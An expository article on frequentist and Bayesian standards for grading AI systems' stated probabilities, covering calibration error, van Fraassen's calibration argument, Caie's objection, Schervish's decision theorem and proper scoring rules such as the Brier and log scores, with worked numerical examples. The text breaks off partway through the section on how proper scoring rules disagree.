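# Frequentist and Bayesian standards for grading an AI system's stated probabilities

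## What it means to grade a stated probability

AI systems attach probabilities to many of their outputs. A language model may answer a question about a drug and add that it is 90% sure. A forecasting system built on such a model may give a 30% chance that a ceasefire will last the year. Anyone who relies on these numbers needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Before AI existed, meteorologists, psychologists and statisticians developed the available standards for human forecasters. They did not agree on a single standard, partly because they disagreed about what a probability is.

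A single outcome can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%. If a system gives 90% to an event and the event does not happen, the 90% may still have been right, because it leaves a one in ten chance of that result. If the event does happen, that does not show that 90% was right either. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what a probability for one particular case could mean, recalls an interview that President Obama gave after American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Obama described the decision as a 55/45 situation, since nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, but that does not tell us whether 55% was the right number on the evidence of the time, or whether 40% or 95% would have been. Nobody can rerun the night many times and count the outcomes, so, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*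 (2022) notes, there is no direct way to measure an individual probability.

Grading many claims is different from grading one. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of early research on human judgment, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) note that if a person gives a probability of .7 to a proposition that turns out false, that alone doesn't invalidate the assessment. But if the person gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the assessments. Most real cases fall between these two. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events has about a 65% chance of at least one miss, even if all ten probabilities are sound. The evidence against a forecaster therefore comes from a collection of claims, and someone has to decide which claims belong in it.

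### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before knowing the outcome. Frequentists and Bayesians, the two main schools in the philosophy of statistics, interpret that number differently.

Frequentists identify a probability with how often something happens in a group of cases, the reference class. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class is the share of the class that has it. The standard meteorological reading of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is also frequentist, and means that three in ten days with weather conditions like today's are followed by a day with rain. (Dawid recounts a survey by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which several pedestrians in New York and Berlin instead thought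 it meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain.) A single-case claim, meaning a claim about one particular event or fact, is either true or false, so a frequentist must place it in a class or decline to give it a number. Richard von Mises, who defined probability over infinite sequences of trials, declined, and wrote that the "probability of death" of one person had no meaning at all. Frequentists who pick a class face the reference class problem, since the same case belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

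For Bayesians, a probability is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The traditional way to define credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Ramsey and de Finetti, is through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in an event regards 90 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition also works for one-off events. Bayesians first require credences to be coherent, which means they must obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain breaks those rules. But a person can give 99.9% to an absurdity and still be coherent, so many Bayesians also look for a way to tie credences to the world. Frank Ramsey, who did much to found this subjective view in the 1920s, asked what credence would be best for someone who habitually infers that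 yellow toadstools are unwholesome. He answered that it would in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. A Bayesian can therefore treat probabilities as degrees of belief and still check them against frequencies.

A forecaster who passes that check is called calibrated. Their stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims they give 70% turn out true. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate overconfidence and underconfidence with someone who often gives a probability of .8. The person is overconfident if only 70% of those claims are true, and underconfident if 95% are. Either judgment applies to the whole set of claims and doesn't show that any particular one was badly judged.

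### Three places to look for an AI system's confidence

Evaluators must first decide which number to grade. It is open to dispute whether an AI system has credences at all, and evaluators have to work with what they can observe. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signals: token probabilities, a stated figure, and behaviour such as hedging. They warn that these are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

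A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the geometric mean is about 0.67.

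A language model computes token probabilities whenever it generates text, so no one has to ask for them. But they give the probability of a string of words after a given piece of text, which need not be the probability that the answer is correct. A true answer that has ten natural phrasings may get a low probability in each of them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text matters in 20 pairings of five open models with four sets of questions. For each answer, they kept the wording, the model's stated confidence and the label of right or wrong fixed, and varied the text before the answer when they read off its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the token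 probabilities or the stated figures.

Stated confidence is the probability an AI system gives, in words or figures, that its own answer is right. An evaluator can get a figure by asking for one along with the answer. This works on almost any task, even when developers do not disclose token probabilities, and users can see the number. But the figure is itself generated text, and it can be quite insensitive to what it is supposed to describe. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Harsha and colleagues that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

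Hedged wording ("probably", "I am not certain") is the signal of uncertainty that people see most often in ordinary use, but it carries no number, so someone has to supply one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fifth Assessment Report defines "likely" as at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. Language models have no such fixed definitions, so researchers rely on how people interpret the words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) maps hedges to probabilities using a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averaged readers' interpretations of 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". Averages can hide differences between readers, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) stresses that people vary substantially in how they interpret the same hedge. It also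 reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless prompting or further training corrects them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that both hedges and stated figures may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

A claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete unless the speaker says which signal it concerns and how the evaluator obtained that signal.

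### Systems A and B

Suppose two AI systems each give one clear probability for each of 100 yes-or-no questions about future events, and 50 of the events happen. System A gives 50% every time. System B gives 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half.

| System | Probability given | Number of questions | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
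| B | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, while System B's probabilities are too extreme at both ends. A 10% chance of yes is a 90% chance of no, so B in effect gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and got 80 right. Luck might account for some of the shortfall. If 90% had been the right probability for each of the 50 questions in B's upper group, and the events were independent, B would still have missed ten or more about one time in forty.

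However, B's numbers separate events that mostly happen from events that mostly do not, a quality called discrimination, which A's numbers lack. Dawid illustrates the difference with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always announces 50%. The other announces only 100% or 0% and is right every time. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps a person decide whether to carry an umbrella. System A is like the first forecaster. System B discriminates much less well than the second and, unlike either forecaster, is not calibrated.

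Which system is better seems to depend largely on what the numbers are for. If a firm relies on B's 90% and sets aside reserves for one failure in ten, two in ten will fail. If a firm must choose 50 of the 100 projects to back, A's numbers won't help it choose, but following B would give it 40 projects that succeed.

### Three standards

In 1968, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy distinguished two ways a stated probability can be good. It has "normative" goodness if it expresses the assessor's true beliefs and conforms to the probability axioms, and "substantive" goodness to the extent that it reflects knowledge of the topic. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who cite this distinction, treat calibration as another kind of adequacy. The standards now used for AI systems differ in which of these qualities they emphasize.

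- **Frequency match** requires that, among the claims given a certain probability, the share that come true equals that probability.
- **Proper scoring** grades each claim against its own outcome, under a rule by which a forecaster expects the best score from reporting what it actually believes.
- **Frequency match in many classes**, or multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases at once.

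The last of these grew out of concerns about fairness. A bank's credit model can be calibrated across all customers and still overstate the risk for one sex and understate it for the other. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) describes how the requirement widened from calibration on a few groups named in advance to calibration on every group that a small computation can identify from the data about each case.

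As stated, frequency match is all or nothing, and almost no real forecaster would pass. Seven claims given 90% cannot come true exactly 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore measure how far a set of forecasts is from calibration, and the resulting number is a calibration error. The common version for AI systems, expected calibration error, sorts the forecasts into M groups (bins) of similar probability and averages the gaps:

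ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |f_m − p_m|, summed over the bins m = 1, …, M

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_m the number in bin m, p_m their average stated probability and f_m the share that came true. System A has one bin and no gap between p_m and f_m, so its error is 0. System B has two bins of equal size, each with a gap of ten percentage points, so its error is 0.10. Adams and Adams used a "mean absolute discrepancy" of the same form for human judges in 1961, and Murphy later proposed a version that squares the gaps.

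Turning a yes-or-no standard into a number requires choices and loses information. When forecasts take many different values, the evaluator must decide how wide the bins are, and with the customary ten equal bins, forecasts of 81% and 89% fall in the same one. The number also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. A hypothetical system C gives 90% and 10% to the same questions as B, but its 90% events all happen and its 10% events never do. C is underconfident and B is overconfident, yet both have a calibration error of 0.10. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in 1976 that none of the measures then available distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence.

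## The frequency standard: stated probabilities should match how often things happen

The simplest reason to grade stated probabilities against frequencies is that people use the probabilities to plan. A hospital that acts on every diagnosis a system rates at 95% wants to know how many of those diagnoses will be wrong. It can find out from the stated probabilities and the outcomes, without settling whether the system believes anything. Some frequentists make a stronger claim, that matching frequencies is the aim of every probability judgment, even a judgment about one event. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen defended this claim in *Calibration* (1983) against objections that had troubled frequentists for decades.

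### Venn's model and Keynes's three questions

Van Fraassen credits the nineteenth-century logician John Venn with perhaps the first explicit frequentist account of what someone is doing when they call rain 30% likely. In Venn's model, the person puts today in a reference class, such as overcast December days, and announces their estimate of the share of those days on which it rains. On this model, an AI system that is 80% sure of an answer is in effect estimating that 80% of answers in some class are right.

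A forecaster often isn't sure which class a case belongs to, and van Fraassen extends the model to allow for that. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a storm front will arrive by noon, and estimates that it rains on 70% of days with a front and 20% of days without one. The probability of rain is then the weighted average of the two rates, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised the main objections in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), and van Fraassen condenses them into three questions. How does the person choose the reference class? Where do they get their frequency estimates? And why should probabilities formed this way obey the probability calculus?

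Van Fraassen thinks the third question is the central one, and he shows why with an example set in Toronto. Someone asks him for the chance of precipitation today. He finds in an almanac that about one day in five has some, and he answers 1/5. Asked next for the chance of snow, he looks outside, sees a cold, overcast December day, and answers 1/3. Each number may be a good estimate for its own class of days. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so he has given precipitation a lower probability than something that guarantees it. This happened because he switched classes between questions; within any one class, snowy days can't outnumber days with precipitation.

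One solution is to set rules for choosing the reference class, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg made the most ambitious attempt to do so. Van Fraassen declines to follow him, arguing that since nobody asks Bayesians for a recipe that leads from evidence to a particular bet, nobody is entitled to ask frequentists for one that leads to a particular class. In both cases, he holds, people may choose within the limits of reason. That seems a fair reply in the dispute between the two schools, but it doesn't help someone grading an AI system, who must still pick the class in which to count.

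### Reasonable judgments and vindicated ones

Van Fraassen answers the third question by distinguishing two ways of evaluating a judgment. Suppose someone decides to spend the evening at a play. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what they knew beforehand, such as the reviews and the ticket price. Whether it was vindicated depends on how good the performance was and what they missed elsewhere. The two are connected in that a decision is unreasonable if it was certain in advance that nothing could vindicate it.

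Bayesians already argue this way, defining vindication in terms of bets as not losing money. Someone who gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. The Dutch Book Theorem says that a person is open to such a sure loss if and only if their probabilities break the rules of probability. Van Fraassen uses the same strategy with frequencies instead of bets. He considers a forecaster's judgments vindicated if they are calibrated.

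To show that calibration is the right measure of success for a frequentist, he proves what he calls the calibration lemma. Imagine a forecaster who follows Venn's description, sorting days into non-overlapping classes and announcing for each day the frequency of rain in its class. If the sorting and the frequencies are both correct for the days being forecast, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

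The proof takes a few lines. Collect all the days on which the forecaster announced the number r. They make up one or more whole classes, B₁ to B_k, and in each of these it rains on a share r of the days. Writing m(B) for the share of all days that fall in class B, and m(rain | B) for the share of days in B with rain:

share of all days with both rain and forecast r = Σ m(Bᵢ) × m(rain | Bᵢ) = r × Σ m(Bᵢ)

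The last sum is the share of days on which the forecaster announced r, so it rained on a share r of those days. For instance, if it rains on 60% of 20 foggy days and 60% of 30 windy days, the forecaster says 60% on all 50 days, and it rains on 12 + 18 = 30 of them, or 60%.

The lemma shows that correct classes and correct estimates produce calibration, but calibration doesn't show that the classes were useful. A forecaster who puts all days in a single class and always announces the average is also calibrated. Van Fraassen acknowledges that using one class for every question would remove all informative content from judgments. He treats informativeness as a second aim in tension with calibration, as boldness is with truth in a scientific theory.

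Van Fraassen also found that the usual way of counting is too coarse. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days, giving 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it rains or snows on 50 days, and there is rain, snow or hail on 60. Of the 200 claims at 30%, 60 are true, which is 30%. Of the 100 claims at 50%, 50 are true. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet gave "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow" every day. His remedy is to count separately for each kind of event at each probability. Expected calibration error pools all the questions at a given level, so it can miss this sort of incoherence.

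### Potential calibration

Perfect calibration is too much to demand of a single judgment. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, gives the example of someone who has a credence of 1/4 that a particular playing card is a diamond, and no opinion about any other card. That credence is obviously sensible, but it can't match the frequency of truths, which for a single claim is either 0 or 1.

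Van Fraassen therefore asks only that the judgment could belong to a calibrated set. A judgment is potentially calibrated if we could add more claims of the same kind, with the same probabilities, and the world might be such that the frequencies come as close as we like to the stated probabilities. The judgment about the card meets this standard because, with the other 51 cards added, 13 of the 52 claims are true.

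The added claims have to be of the same kind, or the test is worthless. Someone could give 1/6 to rain today and 1/6 to no rain today, and then give 1/6 to an ace on each of 1,000 tosses of a fair die. Their calibration over the 1,002 claims will be quite good, although the first two probabilities are absurd. A frequentist would like to count two cases as alike if the forecaster puts them in the same reference class, but forecasters often can't report the classes they use. Van Fraassen gives the example of chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex but famously can't explain how. He therefore defines likeness by the stated probabilities themselves: two days are alike if the forecaster gives the same probability to rain on both, the same to snow on both, and so on for every attribute. This definition also suits language models, since no one can tell a reference class from their output.

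The Toronto forecaster fails the test. On any set of days for which he would give 1/5 for precipitation and 1/3 for snow, the share of days with precipitation is at least as large as the share with snow, because snow is a form of precipitation. But his probability for snow is 2/15 higher than his probability for precipitation, so at least one of the two must miss its frequency by 1/15 or more. This is true for any number of days and any weather, so we can know it in advance.

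A forecaster's probabilities for a case are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the probability calculus. If they obey it, the frequencies in a large enough collection of cases can match them. Probabilities of 20% for rain, 10% for snow and 70% for a dry day match 100 days divided 20, 10 and 70, and for less round numbers a larger collection gives a closer match. If the probabilities break the calculus, some mismatch is unavoidable. The main rule is that the probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to the same total as those of A and B. Frequencies always satisfy this rule, so if the stated probabilities violate it by an amount d, their gaps from the four frequencies must add up to at least d. At least one gap is therefore d/4 or more in every possible extension.

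This also reduces the need for rules for choosing classes. If a forecaster gives 0.2 to "rain all day" and 0.3 to "dry all day", the probability of "one or the other" has to be 0.5, with no need to look for a third class. The philosopher Abner Shimony made a related argument that degrees of belief are meant to match estimates of objective probabilities, and must obey the probability calculus because those estimates do. Weirich's *Calibration* (2009), which has the same title as van Fraassen's paper, defends a revised version of Shimony's argument as a good alternative to the Dutch book argument.

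Van Fraassen's argument is the first frequentist answer to Keynes's third question. But potential calibration is a very weak standard for grading, because every coherent set of probabilities meets it. A system that gives 99% to snow in the Sahara tomorrow is potentially calibrated, as long as it gives 1% to no snow.

The conclusion depends heavily on the likeness condition. Someone who takes the probability of precipitation from the almanac every day, and judges the probability of snow by looking at the sky, could be calibrated on both over the whole year. The incoherence shows up only when we count only days like this one. So an actual record of good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence, even if we count each kind of event separately.

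### Caie's objection

Michael Caie argued in "Calibration and Probabilism" that van Fraassen's principle implies that some people are at fault when they have done nothing wrong. As Mahtani explains it, the argument depends on a sentence which says that someone called Annie does not have a credence of 0.5 or more in that same sentence. The sentence is true if her credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so it isn't paradoxical.

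Suppose Annie understands all this and her credence in the sentence is 0.3. She is calibrated only if about 30% of similar sentences are true. But each similar sentence is true exactly when her credence in it is below 0.5, and she must give each of them 0.3, so all of them are true. If her credence is 0.5 or more, all of them are false. Any credence she picks therefore differs from the frequency by at least 0.5. This makes her irrational by van Fraassen's principle, although her credences may obey every rule of the probability calculus.

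The same problem arises in a less contrived case. Suppose regulators step in whenever a published forecast puts the chance of a bank run at 50% or more, and a run happens if and only if they don't. No forecast the system publishes for such cases can be calibrated.

To repair the argument, Mahtani suggests that perhaps we should ask whether a set of credences could be calibrated at all, regardless of who holds it. Annie's credences can't be calibrated while she holds them, but someone else could hold the same credences about the same sentences and be calibrated. Caie replied beneath her post that this is the best way to save the argument, and that it restores the conclusion that credences should be coherent. But he worries that if calibration matters because it is a goal, Annie should care about how calibrated she herself could be. He thinks a frequentist who takes the goal seriously should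 tell her to get as close to the frequencies as she can, and that this advice sometimes favours incoherent credences.

Annie's best option is a credence of exactly 0.5 in the sentence, which makes the sentence false. The credence that matches the frequency for its negation is then 1, so the two credences add up to 1.5.

Caie calls his reply far from decisive and holds that the same difficulty affects the Dutch book argument and arguments from accuracy. The objection therefore doesn't favour the Bayesian over the frequentist, but it shows that matching frequencies and being coherent can require different probabilities when a forecast affects the event it is about.

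Another response is to use frequencies to test measures of accuracy, instead of making calibration the believer's goal. Williams and Pettigrew (2023) do this in *Consequences of Calibration*, starting from a passage by Ramsey, and say that their approach answers or avoids the problems raised for earlier arguments. Roughly, if three claims in ten are true, and a person must hold the same credence in all ten, a good measure of accuracy should rate 0.3 best. They prove that any continuous measure that adds up claim by claim and passes this test is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that an honest report has a better expected score than any other.

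### Calibrated numbers and better decisions

There is also a practical argument for calibration. The statistician Mark Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way to compare forecasters across all simple problems in which someone must choose between two actions. Suppose we replace each of a forecaster's stated probabilities with the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster stated that probability. Schervish proved that over a run of similar two-way decisions, a person who follows these calibrated probabilities does at least as well as one who follows the originals.

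In the earlier example, System B's two groups of 50 events came true 80% and 20% of the time, so its counterpart gives those figures instead of 90% and 10%. Suppose the events are machine failures that each cost a firm 100, and an inspection that prevents a failure costs 15. Inspecting a machine pays if its probability of failure is above 15%. A firm that follows B skips the 50 machines rated at 10%, and 10 of them fail, which costs 10 × 100 = 1,000. A firm that follows the counterpart inspects those machines for 50 × 15 = 750. Both firms inspect the other 50. If an inspection costs 30 instead, both firms skip the lower group and the correction makes no difference.

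This is because B gives every machine in a group the same number, so anyone who follows B must either inspect them all or inspect none. Using the true frequency to decide leads to the cheaper option. Using the original number may lead to the same option, but it can't do better.

The theorem requires the decisions to be similar. If the ten machines that failed in the lower group were small, with all costs a fifth as large, following B's advice would cost 10 × 20 = 200 and following the counterpart's would cost 10 × 3 + 40 × 15 = 630. The theorem also compares a forecaster only with its own counterpart. System A, which always gives 50%, is calibrated, but if each inspection costs 30, a firm following A would inspect all 100 machines for 3,000. Following the uncalibrated B would cost it 1,500 for inspections and 1,000 for failures, or 2,500 in total.

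The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out a more serious limit. The firm can work out the counterpart only after it knows how many of the 50 machines failed, and by then it has made its decisions. The theorem therefore compares B with a counterpart that already uses information about the outcomes. It identifies what miscalibration cost the firm, but the firm could not have used it to guide its decisions at the time.

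A firm can use an earlier record to recalibrate, which means replacing each stated probability with how often past forecasts at that level came true. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid discusses a forecaster whose 30% forecasts have come true only 20% of the time, so a user might read the next 30% as 20%. Whether this helps depends on how closely the next cases resemble the old ones, which the theorem doesn't address. For an AI system, the resemblance is often doubtful because developers update the model and users change what they ask it.

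### The long run and the finite test

"Calibrated" can describe an infinite sequence of forecasts or a finite set. Dawid uses the first sense, in which only the long-run proportion counts, so no finite record can establish or refute it. A system could give 90% to a million false claims and still be calibrated in this sense if 90% of the infinitely many claims it later gave 90% came true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes a related standard, hypothetical calibration, which compares a credence with the frequency there would be if there were more and more claims of the same kind. Its supporters must accept that there is a definite fact about, for example, what the frequency of heads would be if someone tossed a coin 1,001 times instead of 1,000. That is debatable for a coin and even harder to accept for exam questions put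 to a language model, because the frequency of right answers among further questions "of the same kind" would depend on who wrote them.

A test can check an AI system's calibration only on a finite set of answers. It can show, for example, that 312 of the 400 answers to which the system assigned a 90% probability were right. That result holds whatever the system does later, but it covers only those 400 answers. To conclude anything about other answers, an evaluator has to assume something about how the tested cases relate to the rest.

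If the claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the share that comes true in a set of 50 will typically differ from 90% by about four percentage points through luck alone. Reducing the 95% margin of error to two points requires about 860 claims, all stated at 90%. The share is less reliable when claims depend on each other, since fifty forecasts that all depend on the same election may be little more informative than one.

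People compare forecasters to see who has done better so far or to decide who will do better in future, and a method that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Calibration in the long-run sense depends on forecasts that nobody has yet made, so Schervish judged it unsuitable for comparing forecasters in the present. He used scoring rules to compare past performance.

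## The Bayesian standard: coherent beliefs judged by proper scoring rules

Another reason for Bayesians to use a scoring rule is that it compares a degree of belief directly with the truth, without treating the belief as an estimate of a frequency. On the Bayesian standard, a forecaster's probabilities must first be coherent, and a proper scoring rule then grades each of them against what happened.

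### Bets and penalties

Treating credences as fair betting prices gives people a reason to state them honestly. In Dawid's version of Bruno de Finetti's definition, the price must seem fair to the person whichever side of the bet they take. If someone else picks the side, the person has no reason to misstate the price. A person who believes 0.7 but announces 0.9 may have to spend 90 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, though they think it is worth only 70 cents. If they announce 0.5, they may have to sell the same ticket for 50 cents.

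Bayesians put coherence first because incoherent numbers leave it unclear what the person believes. Someone who gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has put the claim at 60% and, by implication, at 40%. An evaluator can also check coherence before any outcome is known, which makes it a possible test of AI forecasts about the distant future. But absurd credences can be coherent. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

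De Finetti also had a way to elicit credences without a betting opponent. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, describes it as a game for someone who cares only about money. The player receives a dollar for stating a number for each of several claims. When the truth is known, the player repays part of the dollar, depending on the squared gaps between the numbers and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that the bets and the squared penalties lead to the same concept of coherence.

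### Why the penalty is squared

The squared penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Its main rival is the logarithmic score. For a forecast q of a single event, the penalties are:

Brier score = (1 − q)² if the event happens, q² if it does not

Log score = −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

Lower Brier and log scores are better. If the event happens, a 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of 0.105. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81 and 2.303.

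Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and wonders which number q to report. By its own lights, its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term on the right is zero when q is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score from an honest report. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and truth (absolute error), the expected penalty would be

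0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

This keeps falling as q rises, so the forecaster does best to report 100%.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores are therefore proper, but absolute error is not. Raising the gap between the stated probability and the outcome to any power other than two also gives an improper score. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* compares a range of these penalties. Calibration error is also improper, since a forecaster can sometimes lower it by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

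Two is the only exponent on the gap between forecast and outcome for which a forecaster always minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. With an exponent of 3, a forecaster that believes 70% should report about 60%, and with an exponent of 1.5 it should report about 84%.

Absolute error can also favor incoherent beliefs, as Joyce illustrates with a fair die. Someone who gives 1/6 to each face has a total absolute error of 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67, whichever face comes up. Someone who gives 0 to every face has a total error of 1. The second person always does better, despite being certain that the die will show no face at all, which is impossible.

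### The accuracy argument for coherence

The Dutch book argument shows that incoherent credences can cost money. Joyce wanted an argument that doesn't depend on money, so he based his on accuracy. If someone's credences are incoherent, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

If a person gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6² when the claim is true, which add up to 0.52. When the claim is false, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a lower total squared error in either case, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Joyce's own example uses credences that add up to less than 1. Someone who gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation has a larger total error than someone who gives 0.7 and 0.3, whether the claim is true or false.

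The same correction works for any such pair. If the two credences add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total squared error by e²/2, whether the claim is true or false. For 0.6 and 0.6, e is 0.2 and the gain is 0.02. Someone using an AI system's numbers can therefore make this correction without knowing the outcome. The gain is small, though, and the corrected numbers may still be far from the truth.

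No alternative to coherent credences can score better in every possible case. By the definition of a proper score, someone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. An alternative that scored better in every case would also have a better expected score, contradicting that expectation.

The argument extends beyond squared error. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a theorem that connects coherence with being unbeatable in this sense under any proper scoring rule. But the argument depends on the rule being proper. Under absolute error, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total error of 1 whatever happens, as do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so the incoherent person has no reason to change.

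Norton (2017) objects in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that any proof that beliefs must be probabilities requires premises at least as strong as that conclusion. This is true of every valid argument, so the important question is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could have a separate reason to accept the premises.

Joyce offers such a reason, adapting an argument by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. If a person's credences lead them to expect that some other credences would be more accurate, they have a reason not to rely on their own, much like someone who says "it's raining, but I don't believe it". A good measure of accuracy shouldn't put people in this position when their credences are clearly reasonable, such as 1/6 for each face of a fair die. Since any coherent set of credences could be reasonable for someone who knew the objective chances and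 nothing else relevant, the measure has to be proper.

This argument seems reasonably safe from the charge of circularity, because it assumes that coherent credences are sometimes permissible and concludes that incoherent ones never are, which a doubter might not have granted at the start. But not everyone accepts it. The philosopher Patrick Maher defends absolute error as a natural measure, and points out that teachers in effect use it when they average students' marks.

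### One claim and one outcome

A scoring rule requires only a stated probability and an outcome. If a system gives a 90% probability that a ceasefire will last the year, and it does, the Brier score is 0.01, and nobody has to decide which other ceasefires it resembles. Dawid thinks it is usually better to regard a forecast as an estimate of the event itself, which is 1 or 0, than of some underlying "true" probability. Joyce distinguishes estimating from guessing. If someone draws a card from a shuffled deck, the only sensible guesses at whether it is a spade are yes and no, but 1/4 is a good estimate because an estimate only has to be close.

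A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecaster to trust, despite the objection that it is mostly luck. Suppose one forecaster gives the ceasefire 90% and another gives it 50%, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to have the right probability. If the ceasefire lasts, the odds become 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, in favour of the first forecaster, and the reader should be about 64% confident in that forecaster. If it fails, the odds become 0.1/0.5, or 1 to 5, and that confidence should drop to about 17%. A lasting ceasefire is therefore rather weak evidence for the bolder forecast, while a failed one is fairly strong evidence against it.

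The log score measures exactly this evidence. The two forecasters' scores differ by ln 1.8, or 0.59, after a success, and by ln 5, or 1.61, after a failure. Adding log scores over many claims is equivalent to multiplying the odds. If both forecasters repeat their probabilities on ten claims and nine come true, the odds in favour of the first are 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1.

The objection is therefore right about a single score. The score measures how close one stated probability was to the outcome, but it is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill. If the right probability is 50%, then half the time a forecaster who says 90% will still score better than one who says 50%.

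Comparing forecasters also requires care about which questions each one answered. A forecaster who knows the exact chances expects a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.09 on events with a 90% chance. A system can therefore look better than its rival just because it answered easier questions.

### When proper rules disagree

Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but different proper rules can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose each of three forecasters uses a single probability for ten claims, nine of which are true.

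| Forecast on every claim | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.470 |

Both rules rate 90% best, but 99% beats 75% on the Brier score and loses to it on the log score. The Brier score depends on the distance from 90%, and 99% is closer. The log score is much more sensitive to ratios near the extremes. One claim in ten failed. A forecast of 99% implies one failure in a hundred, which is too low by a factor of 10, while 75% implies one in four, which is too high by a factor of only 2.5.

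One way to choose between the rules is to look at the decisions people will make with the forecasts. Joyce sets out a formula, due to Schervish, that gives every proper rule of this kind a weight function w(t):

Penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to 1

Penalty if it does not = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to q

The machine inspections from the previous section illustrate these formulas. Suppose a failure costs 1 and an inspection that prevents it costs t, so a firm should inspect when the probability of failure is above t. If the firm inspects a sound machine, it wastes t. If it skips a machine that then fails, it loses 1 instead of t, which is an extra loss of 1 − t. The penalty adds up these losses over all possible values of t, weighted by w(t).

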